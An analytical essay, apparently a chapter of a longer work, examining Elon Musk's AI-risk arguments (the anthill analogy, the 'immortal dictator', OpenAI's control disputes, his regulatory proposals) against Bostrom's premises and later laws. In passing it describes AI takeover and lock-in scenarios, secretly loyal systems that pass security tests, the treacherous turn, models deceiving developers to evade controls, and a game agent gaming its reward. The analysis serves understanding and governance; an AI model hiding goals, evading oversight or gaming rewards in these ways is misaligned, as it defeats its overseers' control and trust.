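The best text of Musk's remarks is the dialogue list for the cinema version, The Film Collaborative's *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018). He appears beside Russell, Tegmark, Kurzweil and Barrat, among others. He says that DeepMind is "absolutely focused" on creating superintelligence, and that its AI has administrator-level access to Google's servers to save energy in the data centres. He calls this a possible "Trojan Horse", since a small software update would let the AI control all of Google's systems. This is doubtful, because the energy-saving system DeepMind described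 in 2016 recommended settings for cooling equipment, and people decided whether to apply them. Musk may have known of something more, but he gave no evidence for it.

### The anthill

Musk argues in the film that an AI need not be evil to destroy humanity. If it has a goal and people happen to be in the way, it will destroy them "as a matter of course". He compares this to road builders, who do not hate ants but will flatten an anthill on the route. Hawking had made almost the same comparison in a Reddit question-and-answer session in October 2015, using a hydroelectric project instead of a road.

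This analogy makes the academic argument without its technical terms. The builders could have almost any goal (orthogonality), and whatever it is, they need land that others already live on (instrumental convergence). The analogy also corrects the main fault in Musk's 2014 comparison of AI to a demon, which implied that AI would intend harm.

The ant comparison proves less than Musk wanted, though, because ants have survived road building very well. They still outnumber people by more than a million to one. An indifferent power will do a lot of damage, but it would cause extinction only if it also had a use for nearly all the land or a reason to get rid of the ants. Bostrom's paperclip maker would have a use for the land because its goal has no upper limit, and Dewey's machine would have a reason to get rid of people because it guards its own reward button.

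Musk's phrase "without even thinking about it" also fits ants better than people. No ant can switch off a bulldozer, but people could try, so a machine that could plan would have to take them into account. This makes the machine more dangerous to people than a road crew is to ants, but it also gives people some bargaining power for as long as the machine depends on them.

The ants in the path of a road die whether a charity, an elected government or Google ordered it. They would be safe only if the builders cared about ants, and some countries do send ecologists ahead of a new road to move protected animals. The equivalent for AI is a machine that values people, which is why Bostrom recommends research on control.

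### Who is the dictator?

At the very end of the film, Musk says that the least frightening future he can think of is one with "democratized AI", because one company or small group with a "god-like" superintelligence could take over the world. He says an evil human dictator will at least die, but an AI would not, and so there would be "an immortal dictator from which we could never escape". According to a closing title, the AI industry has "almost no regulations".

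The argument has three steps.

1. A small group gains a lead large enough to dominate the world.
2. Human tyrants die, but an AI does not.
3. The rule therefore never ends.

Halfway through his argument, Musk switches from a company or group that takes over the world to an AI that lives forever. He never says which of them would be in charge.

Journalists described the dictator differently. Ducharme wrote that anyone who developed such an AI could become the immortal dictator. GeekWire described an "evil but superintelligent computer" and compared it with Hitler, whom Musk does not mention in the dialogue list. Live Science's *Elon Musk Worries That AI Research Will Create an 'Immortal Dictator'* described a network of millions of computers, then quoted the anthill passage to show that this dictator need not be evil. Von Aue's *Elon Musk Warns A.I. Superintelligence Could Become "Immortal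 Dictators"* also joined the dictator and anthill passages, although scenes about brain surgery, a stock-market crash and Facebook come between them in the film.

At least three kinds of dictator would fit Musk's words.

| Who rules | Can the makers control the AI? | What the owner's death changes | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine, for its own goals | No | Nothing | Research on control, or delay |
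| A living owner, through an obedient machine | Yes | It opens the question of an heir | Checks on owners, AI in many hands |
| A machine that carries out a dead owner's orders | Yes, even after the owner dies | Nothing | Limits on orders that nobody can revoke |

The remedies for these two dangers can work against each other. Research on control addresses the danger in Musk's anthill analogy, that an AI will destroy humanity because it is in the way. It aims to make a superintelligence reliably do what its owner wants, which would also help a would-be tyrant. Musk's own remedy, spreading AI widely, helps only against such an owner, not against an AI that no one controls.

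### The lead

The size of the group that builds a superintelligence matters a great deal if its owner rules, but hardly matters if the machine rules for itself, because a parliament could lose control of it as easily as a start-up could.

Tyrants have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, a coup by Soviet hardliners in Moscow failed partly because commanders would not storm the Russian parliament. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this protection, even in an established democracy. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI company could build systems with a secret loyalty, such as military robots that pass every security test and later carry out a coup. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable systems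 to themselves and use them to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons better than their opponents.

In all these cases the AI obeys its owner, so the owner is the dictator. The secret loyalty works like Bostrom's treacherous turn, except that a person planted the hidden goal. Testing the system's behaviour would miss it, because the system would behave well until it could act on that goal.

Davidson and his co-authors want AI companies to enforce rules against misuse and to audit their systems for hidden loyalties. They also want several parties to have access to the most advanced systems, and governments to buy from more than one supplier. This is narrower than Musk's "democratized AI" because it would give comparable systems to institutions that are supposed to check one another, but not to malicious individuals.

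### Death and succession

Musk's second step has an academic precedent. In *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter in the same Oxford volume as Yudkowsky's, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) asks why totalitarian regimes have been so brief. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years and ended in military defeat. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese go back to fairly normal lives. If such regimes are short-lived by nature, they are hardly a global catastrophic risk, but if they were merely unlucky, a later one might last.

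In a passage that Econlib (2005) printed before the book came out, Caplan answers that "succession is the key to longevity". A totalitarian state needs new leaders who still believe in it. But as long as freer countries exist, the likely successors will find out about them, and some will stop believing in their own system.

This supports Musk, with two qualifications. First, a tyrant's death matters because it puts the succession in doubt, and regimes sometimes manage the succession. In North Korea, power passed from father to son in 1994 and to the grandson in 2011. Second, foreign armies brought down Hitler's regime, and they would have defeated an immortal Hitler as well.

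Caplan's reasoning also implies that a tyranny could last without AI. If it covered the whole world, its future leaders would have no freer country to compare it with, and each generation of them could hand power to the next. He estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would appear within the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more, though he called the figure guesswork (Econlib, 2008).

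An AI that ruled for itself would never need a successor, but a person who ruled through an AI they owned eventually would, though perhaps later than usual. In Paine's film, Kurzweil predicts that AI will let people understand ageing and stop it. Musk says that AI must not be "the Other" and that people will have to merge with it or be left behind. A ruler who had both stopped ageing and merged with AI would be human and immortal, so Musk's consolation that an evil dictator will at least die would no longer hold. Musk does not mention this possibility.

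### Does "immortal" mean "for ever"?

A ruler who cannot die of old age can still lose power. Suppose that each leader of a regime rules for $L$ years, that each change of leader has a chance $s$ of ending the regime, and that war, revolt or anything else ends it with a chance $d$ in any year. The chance that it survives for $T$ years is roughly

$$P(T) = (1-s)^{T/L} \times (1-d)^{T}$$

With invented figures of 25 years for $L$, 20 per cent for $s$ and 0.1 per cent for $d$, the regime has about 1 chance in 20,000 of lasting a thousand years. If its leader never dies, the first factor disappears and the chance rises to 37 per cent. Over ten thousand years, though, even an immortal leader's regime has only about 1 chance in 20,000 of surviving. For the rule never to end, $d$ would also have to shrink almost to zero, and Musk says nothing about that.

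Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of values exactly, and to run institutions that pursued those values for millions and perhaps trillions of years. "Lock-in" means a state of the world, such as a regime or a set of values, that nobody can change any longer.

Human institutions drift from their founders' intentions partly because new people have to interpret what the founders wrote. An institution run by AI could store a digital mind that understood those intentions and consult it about every hard case. Copies kept in many places could check one another and replace any that were damaged or altered. If the institution also had no military rival, very little could end it.

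This resembles the last row of the table, in which a machine keeps enforcing a dead owner's wishes. But the locked-in values could also be decent, such as a guarantee of basic rights. The three authors argue only that lock-in would be feasible, not that anyone will attempt it or succeed. No institution has ever lasted a million years, so their case rests on what is known about computers and error correction.

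A superintelligence that kept improving itself would also have successors of a kind, because each new version might have slightly different goals from the last. Some of the researchers Musk's money supported in 2015 were working on this problem, hoping to ensure that a safe machine would stay safe through many rewrites. A solution would equally help a tyrannical machine preserve its goals.

### Good singletons and bad ones

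Musk's dictator is a special case of the singleton, which Bostrom (2005) had already defined in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single authority at the top. That authority can prevent any threat, from inside or outside, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the main features of its domain. An immortal dictator from whom nobody can escape has both powers.

Bostrom's term is neutral, however. A singleton would not have to run everyday life, and because it would have no rivals, it could end arms races, including the race in which the least careful AI team wins. Bostrom accepts that if the singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation does too. For him, whether a singleton is good depends on its goals, while Musk's "least scary" future has no singleton.

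Caplan's view supports Musk's here. He warned that people who turn to world government to protect against global catastrophes could easily help bring about totalitarianism, which he considered the greater threat. Someone who thinks a misaligned superintelligence would kill everybody has reason to disagree, since a bad government that leaves people alive is better than extinction.

Caplan's warning is also relevant to the international oversight that Musk had suggested at MIT. Unlike an international agency that only collected information, one that could stop any AI project in any country would hold part of a singleton's first power, because it could keep rivals from arising.

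### "One mind to rule the world"

Musk had worried about a dictatorship for at least two years before the film. On 21 February 2016 Brockman asked him how much OpenAI should offer the researchers it wanted to hire. Musk replied the next day that OpenAI should pay whatever it took, and added that if DeepMind won, it would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy".

Musk cited nothing to show that DeepMind had such a philosophy. Its stated aim was to build general intelligence, which is different from wanting a single mind in charge. The email is as ambiguous as the film, since the "mind" could be an AI or the man who owned it. Musk did think the danger was close. In an email sent three days earlier, which OpenAI has published, he guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10 per cent within two or three years.

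Someone who mainly fears a dictator with AI will want to build it before the wrong owner does, and Musk's instruction to pay whatever it took follows from that. His anthill comparison supports the opposite approach, because if any owner would lose control, everybody has reason to slow down.

Brockman saw the conflict, and in January 2018 he wrote to Musk that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI should adopt a "better red than dead" outlook. The slogan came from Cold War campaigners who would rather live under communism than die in a nuclear war. Applied to AI, it means that OpenAI should let a rival win rather than join a reckless race. Earlier that day Musk had written that without dramatic action everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance".

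### The same fear, turned on Musk

By then Musk's colleagues had already applied the dictator argument to him. In August 2017, during discussions about a for-profit company, Brockman and Sutskever met Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between. According to Field's summary of her notes, they would compromise on much else but insisted on an "ironclad" agreement that no one person would have absolute control of AGI, and that power over the company would be spread after the first two or three years. Musk replied that this was "very annoying" and that they should start their own company.

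On 13 September he proposed a board on which he would have the right to appoint four directors, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats. He would "unequivocally have initial control", but the board would soon grow, probably to 16 members if it really was going to decide the fate of the world. At that size he would have a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum.

A rule in the same email made the promise less secure than it sounds. All but one of the existing directors had to approve any addition to the board or removal from it, so any two of the seven could block a change. Musk's four appointees could therefore have kept their majority indefinitely, and he would have lost control only with his consent. This does not show that he meant to stay in control, and the other three directors could have blocked newcomers too.

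Sutskever sent the email headed "Honest Thoughts" a week later, on behalf of Brockman and himself. They wrote that Musk was afraid Hassabis could create "an AGI dictatorship", and that they were too. They said it was therefore a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk "could become a dictator if you chose to". The dictator in this email is clearly a person. To show how much control mattered to Musk, they recalled that he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, while saying that he hated the job.

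They also rejected his assurance that their greatest power was their freedom to leave. They argued that once the company was on track to build AGI, it would matter far more than any individual. *AI-Enabled Coups* later made a similar point, that staff can restrain a leader by quitting only while the leader still needs them.

Musk replied nine minutes later. "Guys, I've had enough," he wrote. "This is the final straw." He said they could start something of their own or continue with OpenAI as a non-profit, and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they had firmly committed to staying. Otherwise, he said, he was a fool giving them free money to create a start-up. He added that this was not an ultimatum to accept the earlier terms, which were "no longer on the table". He did not respond to the argument about dictatorship. In early October, according to OpenAI, Zilis passed on a request that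 they show their commitment to the non-profit by giving him two more seats on its board.

He gave a fuller answer in court in April 2026. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports that he accused the others of breaking their agreement and thought they wanted as many of the shares as possible. Ortutay (2026), in *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*, reports his claim that new investors would have diluted his stake, as they had at Tesla, where he had started with a majority and now owned about 15 per cent. The comparison supports his point about ownership but gives less reassurance that he would have given up control, since he still ran Tesla. OpenAI's side answered that he had given no assurance that he would ever give up his majority on the board.

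Two weeks later, Altman testified that the co-founders had asked Musk what would happen to his control of OpenAI when he died. In Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Altman recalls Musk's answer as "maybe I should pass it to my children". Altman also said that Musk had refused to sign a contract limiting his control to the early days. Fortune (2026) quotes Altman as saying that the founders had never wanted one person to control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are".

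Altman was Musk's opponent in the case and was describing a conversation from nearly nine years earlier, which the emails from that month do not mention. If he remembered correctly, Musk's answer was hereditary succession, which has kept the Kim family in power in North Korea. The question was a good one either way, because the four seats came with a block of shares, and shares can be inherited. The jury did not have to decide whose account was right because it found that Musk had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reports that the judge was ready to dismiss the claims on the spot.

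## 2018: Musk's last proposals and what governments did

During 2018 Musk described the regulator he wanted more precisely than before, but he lost hope that any government would create it. He was already pessimistic by November 2017. Futurism's *Elon Musk Claims We Only Have a 10 Percent Chance*, citing a *Rolling Stone* profile published that month, reports that he told Neuralink's staff that efforts to make AI safe had "a five to 10 percent chance of success".

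He did not define success or give a date. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk warns there’s only a small chance artificial intelligence won’t kill* (2017) took him to mean that AI would probably kill everybody. On that reading, the risk would be 90 per cent or more, at least nine times Ord's later guess for the following hundred years. But failure could also mean losing control of machines that then treat people well, a possibility Musk himself raised the next year. He told *Rolling Stone* that he did not have all the answers and invited suggestions.

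### South by Southwest

On 11 March 2018, Musk took questions at the South by Southwest festival in Austin, Texas. His interviewer was Jonathan Nolan, co-creator of *Westworld*, a television series about robots. An audience member asked why Musk's view of AI differed from that of other experts. According to MedCity News (2018), he replied that such people "think they know more than they do". He said they define themselves by their intelligence, so they dislike the idea that a machine could be smarter than they are.

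Vanity might explain why an expert was wrong about AI, but Musk did not show that the experts were wrong. Brooks and Etzioni had given reasons for disagreeing with him the previous summer, and he did not address them. He relied instead on his claim to be "very close" to the cutting edge, although OpenAI had announced less than three weeks earlier that he was leaving its board.

His evidence was the speed of DeepMind's game-playing programs. He said that in six to nine months AlphaGo had gone from losing to reasonably good Go players to beating the European champion, then Lee Sedol, then the reigning world champion. The three victories alone took nineteen months, from October 2015 to May 2017. He also called the rate of improvement exponential, and ratings that DeepMind published in 2017 allow a check. On the Elo scale, which chess players also use, the odds that the stronger of two players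 wins are roughly

$$\text{odds} = 10^{\,d/400}$$

where $d$ is the difference between their ratings. The AlphaGo that beat the European champion had a rating of 3,144, and the version that beat Lee five months later had 3,739. The difference of 595 points gives the later version odds of about 31 to 1, which is close to a doubling every month. Ten months after that, a new version with a rating of 4,858 had odds of about 630 to 1 against the program that beat Lee. Then progress slowed. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without studying any human games, reached 5,185 by October 2017, for odds of 6.6 to 1 against its predecessor.

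"Exponential" was therefore a fair word for AlphaGo's strength at Go until early 2017, but the ratings measure only skill at Go. Musk also cited AlphaZero, a later program, which he said could play any game once given the rules. DeepMind had trained it on chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and had to train it separately for each. In all three, both players can see the whole board. The programs' results were good evidence that a machine could pass the best human players quickly and without human teachers, and that experts had misjudged how soon this would happen, but much weaker evidence about machines that have to cope with the world outside a game.

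In the same answer he predicted that by the end of 2019 self-driving cars would handle "essentially all modes of driving" and be at least 100 to 200 per cent safer than a human driver. Teslas could not do this by then. Musk had admitted earlier in the session that people considered him optimistic about dates.

He then asked for a public body to "confirm that everyone is developing AI safely". In Spaceship's edited *Elon Musk transcript* (2018), the body has "insight and oversight". Preliasco's article for the festival's magazine, *Our Last Innovation?* (2018), and MedCity News both have "insight and then oversight". The word "then" keeps the order Musk had set out on Tesla's earnings call, with insight first.

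In 2014 Musk had compared AI to nuclear weapons as a reason to be careful. In Austin he used the comparison to argue for regulation, because nobody would let just anyone build nuclear warheads, and AI was "far more dangerous than nukes". Taken seriously, the comparison supports something much stricter than he proposed, since governments do not allow private companies to build warheads at all, even under safety inspections.

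### "This was futile"

Six months later Musk was a guest on comedian Joe Rogan's popular podcast. In The Singju Post's transcript, Rogan asks whether AI is one of his main worries. Musk says it worries him less than it did, mostly because he has taken "more of a fatalistic attitude". He says "nobody listened" during the years he tried to persuade people to slow AI down and regulate it, and he calls the effort "futile".

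He explained the failure with the argument he had made to the governors, that regulation usually comes years after the harm. His new example was the seat belt, which he said car makers had resisted for more than a decade even though the numbers were "extremely obvious". His timeline was about right, since Ford offered belts as an option in the mid-1950s and the federal government did not require them in new cars until 1968. Musk thought ten years would be too long to wait to regulate AI.

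Musk's seat belt example weakens the case for his plan, though he seems not to have noticed. Officials knew in the 1950s that seat belts saved lives, but the industry still delayed the rule. Musk expected a government that understood AI to be frightened into acting, but companies could delay an agency that had only that understanding, particularly if they had more money than the car makers did.

Musk also changed his account of the danger. He told Rogan that AI would definitely escape human control, but that this was "not necessarily bad" and might even turn out well. In the meantime he expected people to use AI as a weapon against one another, and thought this was the most likely danger on the way to more serious AI. A regulator could still help with weapons, but if loss of control was certain, it is hard to see how any public body could confirm that everyone was developing AI safely. Musk's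 odds from the previous year leave more room for action than his fatalism does. If failure meant extinction, raising the chance of success from 5 to 6 per cent would have saved an expected 76 million lives in a world of 7.6 billion people.

### A committee he did not expect

Musk made his most specific proposal on 2 November 2018, in an interview with Kara Swisher for the podcast *Recode Decode*. *Why Elon Musk Fears Artificial Intelligence*, a Vox article by Kelsey Piper copied on NowComment, quotes the passage. Musk wanted a government committee to spend "a year or two gaining insight" into AI and perhaps other dangerous technologies. The committee would then write rules "in consultation with industry", choosing those most likely to make the arrival of AI safe. When Swisher asked whether he saw this happening, Musk said he did not.

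Musk told Swisher, for the first time, how long the study stage would last and who would help write the rules. But he no longer mentioned the strongest part of the proposal he had made in Providence in 2017, a regulator that could make every company pause until it was satisfied. The committee he now described had no stated power to stop anyone. The plan had become weaker as he lost hope in it, although he may simply have left the pause out of a short answer.

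Musk told Swisher that he had "very high regard" for Larry Page and Demis Hassabis but saw value in independent oversight of Google and DeepMind, where AI power was most concentrated. Later that month, in remarks quoted by Axios, he compared people to "children in a playground" who worry more about name-calling than about whether AI will destroy humanity.

### What Musk never specified

The first gap in Musk's proposals was which systems the regulator would cover. Eurasia Review's *Elon Musk Warns ‘AI Is Far More Dangerous Than Nukes’* reports that he said at South by Southwest that narrow AI would lead to job losses and better weapons but, unlike digital superintelligence, was not a "species-level risk". That suggests a regulator for a few advanced laboratories. But a year later, Global Government Forum's *Elon Musk urges governments to protect public from AI* (2019) quotes him asking for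 an agency to oversee "anything related to AI", which would include spam filters.

In 2018 a regulator could have decided which AI systems to cover by the number of calculations used to train them. That May, OpenAI published estimates that put AlphaGo Zero at very roughly $2 \times 10^{23}$ calculations. Later laws use a threshold of $10^{26}$, which is 500 times higher and would have covered no company in 2018. Any threshold would have needed regular revision, and a small system can still be dangerous, but it is easier to apply a threshold than a definition of intelligence.

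Musk did not propose a safety test for AI either, although he gave one for cars. Americans had about 1.1 road deaths for every 100 million miles driven. If "100 to 200 percent safer" means half to a third as many deaths, his self-driving cars would have had to lower that figure to between 0.37 and 0.55, which anybody could check. He named no comparable measurement for a laboratory training an advanced AI, so his public body would have had to devise one before it could confirm that the laboratory was working safely.

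He also did not mention penalties. In the earlier example of two companies that each gain 3 by hurrying, only a fine larger than 3 makes them careful. If a regulator can only publish its findings, embarrassment may restrain a company that sells to the public but is unlikely to stop one that expects to dominate the world.

He also left out other countries, suggesting no treaty, inspections or international agency in any of the three interviews. "Everyone" in his Austin proposal presumably included Chinese laboratories, but an American public body could not inspect them. The omission is surprising because in September 2017 he had called competition between nations over AI the most likely cause of a third world war.

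### What Congress did

When Swisher asked about a committee, Musk said that "to the best of my knowledge, this is not occurring", but members of both parties had introduced a similar proposal, the FUTURE of AI Act, in the House and the Senate on 12 December 2017. According to Nextgov's *Congress wants to set the stage for AI regs* (2017), the act would have created a federal committee whose advice could extend to regulation. Gin (2018) counted three new bills in two months that proposed such a committee.

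Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* (2017), which Congress did not pass, the Secretary of Commerce would have appointed 19 voting members: five from universities or research, six from industry, six from civil society and two from trade unions. They would have had 540 days to report, and the Secretary another 90 to send recommendations to Congress. The total, about a year and nine months, is within the "year or two" that Musk proposed eleven months later.

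The resemblance ends there. The committee could have held hearings and received evidence, but the bill gave it no power to make companies hand over information about unpublished work. Private donors could have covered up to half of its annual spending, and the bill did not bar donations from the companies it was studying. *Young Introduces Bill to Promote and Understand the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), from Senator Todd Young's office, describes the aim as "an enabling environment" for AI. The bill defined artificial general intelligence as a "notional future" system at least as advanced as a person and asked for advice on it. But its list of subjects for study, which included investment, jobs, bias, privacy and rural communities, did not mention loss of control.

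The definition of AI had five parts, one of which covered any set of techniques, including machine learning, designed to approximate "some cognitive task". Etzioni had warned that nobody could define the field well enough to regulate it. The sponsors dealt with this by letting the committee revise the definitions as it learned, which is an advantage of studying AI before regulating it.

The bill never reached a vote. LegiScan's *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* (2017) lists the Senate version as dead after its referral to committee. Congress later set up a National AI Advisory Committee under a different law, which took effect in January 2021. That committee first met in 2022 and also had no power over companies.

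A House subcommittee on information technology also began hearings on AI in February 2018, and its third session, on 18 April, dealt with public policy (House Subcommittee on Information Technology, *Game Changers*, 2018). That September, the subcommittee's chairman and its senior Democrat published their conclusions in *Rise of the Machines* (Hurd and Kelly, 2018), which concentrated on jobs, privacy, bias and malicious use. They wanted a widely accepted standard for measuring the safety of AI products before Congress passed any new regulations. They had noticed the gap in Musk's proposal but treated it as a reason to wait.

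Congress did create the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, in the annual defence act that President Donald Trump signed on 13 August 2018. Its task was to work out how the United States could advance AI for defence. Its chairman, the former Google head Eric Schmidt, had said in May that Musk was "exactly wrong" about AI. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission warned that the country was not ready to compete with China and asked for billions of dollars in research money. It opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, which Musk had supported in 2015. It did address his fear of a military AI that strikes first, recommending that only people should be able to authorise the use of nuclear weapons and that Washington seek the same promise from Russia and China.

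Congress was therefore studying AI when Musk told Swisher that nobody was, but with the aim of getting ahead. Similarly, a House of Lords committee in Britain concluded in April 2018 that general regulation of AI would be inappropriate at that stage.

The governors whom Musk had addressed in Providence took longer to act. The National Governors Association's 2024 page *Governors Leading on Artificial Intelligence* lists 20 states whose governors or agencies had acted on AI since August 2023, "in the absence of federal regulation". By then six years had passed since Musk's speech, and ChatGPT had made the subject familiar to voters. The page does not mention Musk. At the association's 2024 winter meeting, Burgum, who had asked Musk about hackers in 2017, led a discussion with Marc Andreessen, an investor who had argued publicly against AI regulation.

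### The laws of 2025 and 2026

American law on advanced AI has since come mainly from California, New York and Illinois. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the payments news site The Paypers, describes the California and New York laws, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois law.

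| Law | In effect from | Insight | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | Fines |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Registration, published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | Fines of up to 1 million dollars for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Disclosure rules similar to the other two | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

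These laws cover most of Musk's first stage. Companies must tell the public how they manage serious risks and tell the state when something goes wrong. In California, they must report a model that deceives its developers to get around their controls, if this clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe. Such deception is close to Bostrom's treacherous turn, though companies can report it only if someone notices it.

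The laws also fill two gaps that Musk left, by specifying which developers they cover and setting penalties. California's applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and its main duties fall on developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies, is above 500 million dollars. New York uses the same revenue figure. Musk's AI company, xAI, probably qualifies, since Axios reports that SpaceX acquired it and SpaceX's revenue would therefore count. A fine of 1 million dollars is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for developers this large, so it is unlikely to outweigh the profit from being first.

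His second stage is much less complete. Musk suggested consulting industry about the rules, but in California industry largely writes them. The state requires each large developer to write its own safety framework and fines developers that break theirs, so it does not decide what counts as safe. Illinois will add an outside check from 2028, but auditors can only be as strict as the standard they audit against.

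There is little evidence that he caused any of this. He first asked for oversight eleven years before the earliest of the three laws, and the legislators acted after chatbots had reached hundreds of millions of people. The best evidence for his influence is his public support in August 2024 for California's SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Newsom vetoed the bill and asked a group of experts for advice, and the group's report informed SB 53. Fei-Fei Li, one of the group's leaders, had answered Musk's 2017 warning to the governors by saying that machines have no values of their own.

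### Who can stop a laboratory?

As of December 2026, no American regulator can order the kind of pause Musk described in Providence. A company does not need a licence to train a model, and none of the three state laws lets officials order it to stop. The Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete algorithms built with improperly obtained data, but as a penalty for breaking consumer law. A president might try to use emergency powers, but nobody has tested them for this purpose. Even the European Union's AI Act, which lets the European Commission restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, covers sales in Europe rather than research.

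The federal government did briefly require some insight. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest models, above the same $10^{26}$ threshold, to tell the government about their training and safety tests. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, when Musk was one of his closest advisers.

Fortune's 2026 article *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* describes his proposal that competitors examine one another's models before release, with the government stepping in only as a last resort. He had earlier put a public body first. Rival labs have expertise that a new agency would lack, and each has a reason to look hard for faults in a competitor's work. They also have a reason to exaggerate those faults, or to go easy on one another so that all can release sooner. A review before release would come after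 training, too late for the danger Musk described in 2014, when he doubted that companies could keep a bad superintelligence from escaping into the internet.

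## Which premises Musk adopted, changed and left out

Bostrom's argument has ten premises, counting the strategic ones and the remedy. Between 2014 and 2018 Musk publicly stated six of them, hinted at two and stated half of another. He also funded the research that Bostrom recommended, though he later talked mostly about other remedies. The table gives the best piece of evidence for each verdict. It separates his public statements from his private writing because the two sometimes conflict.

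| Bostrom's premise | In public | Best public evidence | In private |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Machines can surpass people | Stated, as a forecast | Paine's film, 2018: superintelligence that "far exceeds any human" | Assumed |
| 2. The takeoff may be fast | Stated | Asilomar panel, 2017: a "matter of days" | Not argued |
| 3. Intelligence and goals are independent | Hinted at | *StarTalk*, 2015: the utility function is of "stupendous importance" | Absent |
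| 4. Different goals lead to the same means | Hinted at | Axios interview, 2018: people drove other apes into small habitats | Absent |
| 5. Goals are hard to specify | Stated | Herzog's film, 2016: a fund's AI starts a war | Absent |
| 6. Testing and confinement can fail | Confinement stated, testing absent | MIT, 2014: the magician's pentagram | Confinement doubted, 2014 |
| 7. The leader may dominate the world | Stated, as a tyranny | Paine's film, 2018: a small group "could take over the world" | Stated, 2016 |
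| 8. Races erode caution | Stated | Governors' meeting, 2017: a competitor "will crush you" | OpenAI told to hurry, 2016 |
| 9. The first failure may be final | Stated, not explained | Governors' meeting, 2017: reacting will be "too late" | Contradicted, 2015 |
| 10. Research on control comes first, and developers collaborate | Funded, then overshadowed | The gift of January 2015 | Collaboration accepted, 2018 |

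### The premises he stated

Bostrom's argument needed only the claim that machines can surpass people, and he did not claim to know a precise date. Musk turned this possibility into a forecast, saying in Paine's film that people were "rapidly headed" towards superintelligence and that this was "pretty obvious", as Live Science reports. Experts were closer to Bostrom. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), a response to Bostrom's book and to Musk and Hawking, referred to a survey in which the most-cited living AI scientists strongly expected a machine that could do most human jobs by the end of the century, but thought it very difficult to say when. By treating superintelligence as an approaching event rather than a remote possibility, Musk gave a reason to write rules and not just to fund research.

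Musk's speeches to officials hardly touch on a fast takeoff, but he stated the idea plainly in January 2017, on a panel at the Asilomar conference with Bostrom, Hassabis and Kurzweil. According to Big Think, he said that an AI would one day match "the smartest most inventive human" and then, within days, become smarter than all of humanity. This is near the fast end of the range of takeoff speeds that Bostrom considered.

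Musk had another reason to think about speed that summer. On 12 July, three days before he spoke to the governors in Providence, Sutskever emailed him a plan for OpenAI. In the email, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sutskever predicted that in as little as four years an overnight experiment could be large enough to give "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", though the right algorithm might take two to four years more. Musk told the governors to act early but left out his best reason for having a regulator in place beforehand, which was that the change might take days.

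Musk explained racing clearly in public, but in private he urged OpenAI to move quickly. In February 2016 he told his colleagues there to "imbue the company with a high sense of urgency", and wrote that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. That rule is prudent for one company, but if every laboratory follows it, each believes its rivals are closer than they are, and all of them hurry. Altman had called OpenAI "a Manhattan Project for AI" when he first proposed it. The scientists who pressed for the original Manhattan Project also overestimated a rival, because they feared a German atomic bomb that Germany was never close to building.

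The technical premise Musk stated most often was that goals are hard to specify, and he always illustrated it with invented examples. A real example came later from OpenAI. Metz describes how its researchers trained a system to score points in a boat-racing video game, and the system did so by spinning in circles, hitting walls and ramming other boats. This is a small case of perverse instantiation that did not require a superintelligence.

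Of the six premises, the idea that the first failure may be final is the hardest to attribute to Musk. By "too late" he may have meant only that agencies take years to set up. In his 2015 reply to Hassabis, he described a disaster that people survive and answer with a ban. His clearest statement of finality, about a dictator "from which we could never escape", concerns a regime rather than a laboratory accident.

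### The premises he hinted at or left out

Musk said many times that a machine can do harm without malice. He never quite stated a separate claim, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent machine can have almost any goal. His examples depend on it, though. He told Tyson that the choice of utility function mattered enormously, but it would hardly matter if great intelligence brought good values with it. In his speeches he offered no answer to anyone who believed that a clever enough machine would work out what is right.

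Musk came closest to instrumental convergence in November 2018, when he told Axios that human beings, having outgrown the other primates in intelligence, had squeezed them "into a very small habitat". Farmers, loggers, miners and city builders had different goals, but nearly all of them needed the land where the other apes lived. Musk did not draw the general lesson that different goals can require the same resources. In his other comparison that year, the anthill in Paine's film, the ants only "happen" to be in the way, whereas instrumental convergence implies that people would be in the way of almost any powerful machine.

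The same gap appears in his remarks about Mars. Shortlist's *Real life Tony Stark fears AI could 'delete' humans* quotes him as saying in October 2014 that an apocalypse "may follow people from Earth". A machine would need a reason to cross space after a few colonists, such as a wish for more resources or for safety from people who might build a rival machine. Musk gave no such reason except in the case of the spam filter, which would have a reason to pursue anyone who could still send email.

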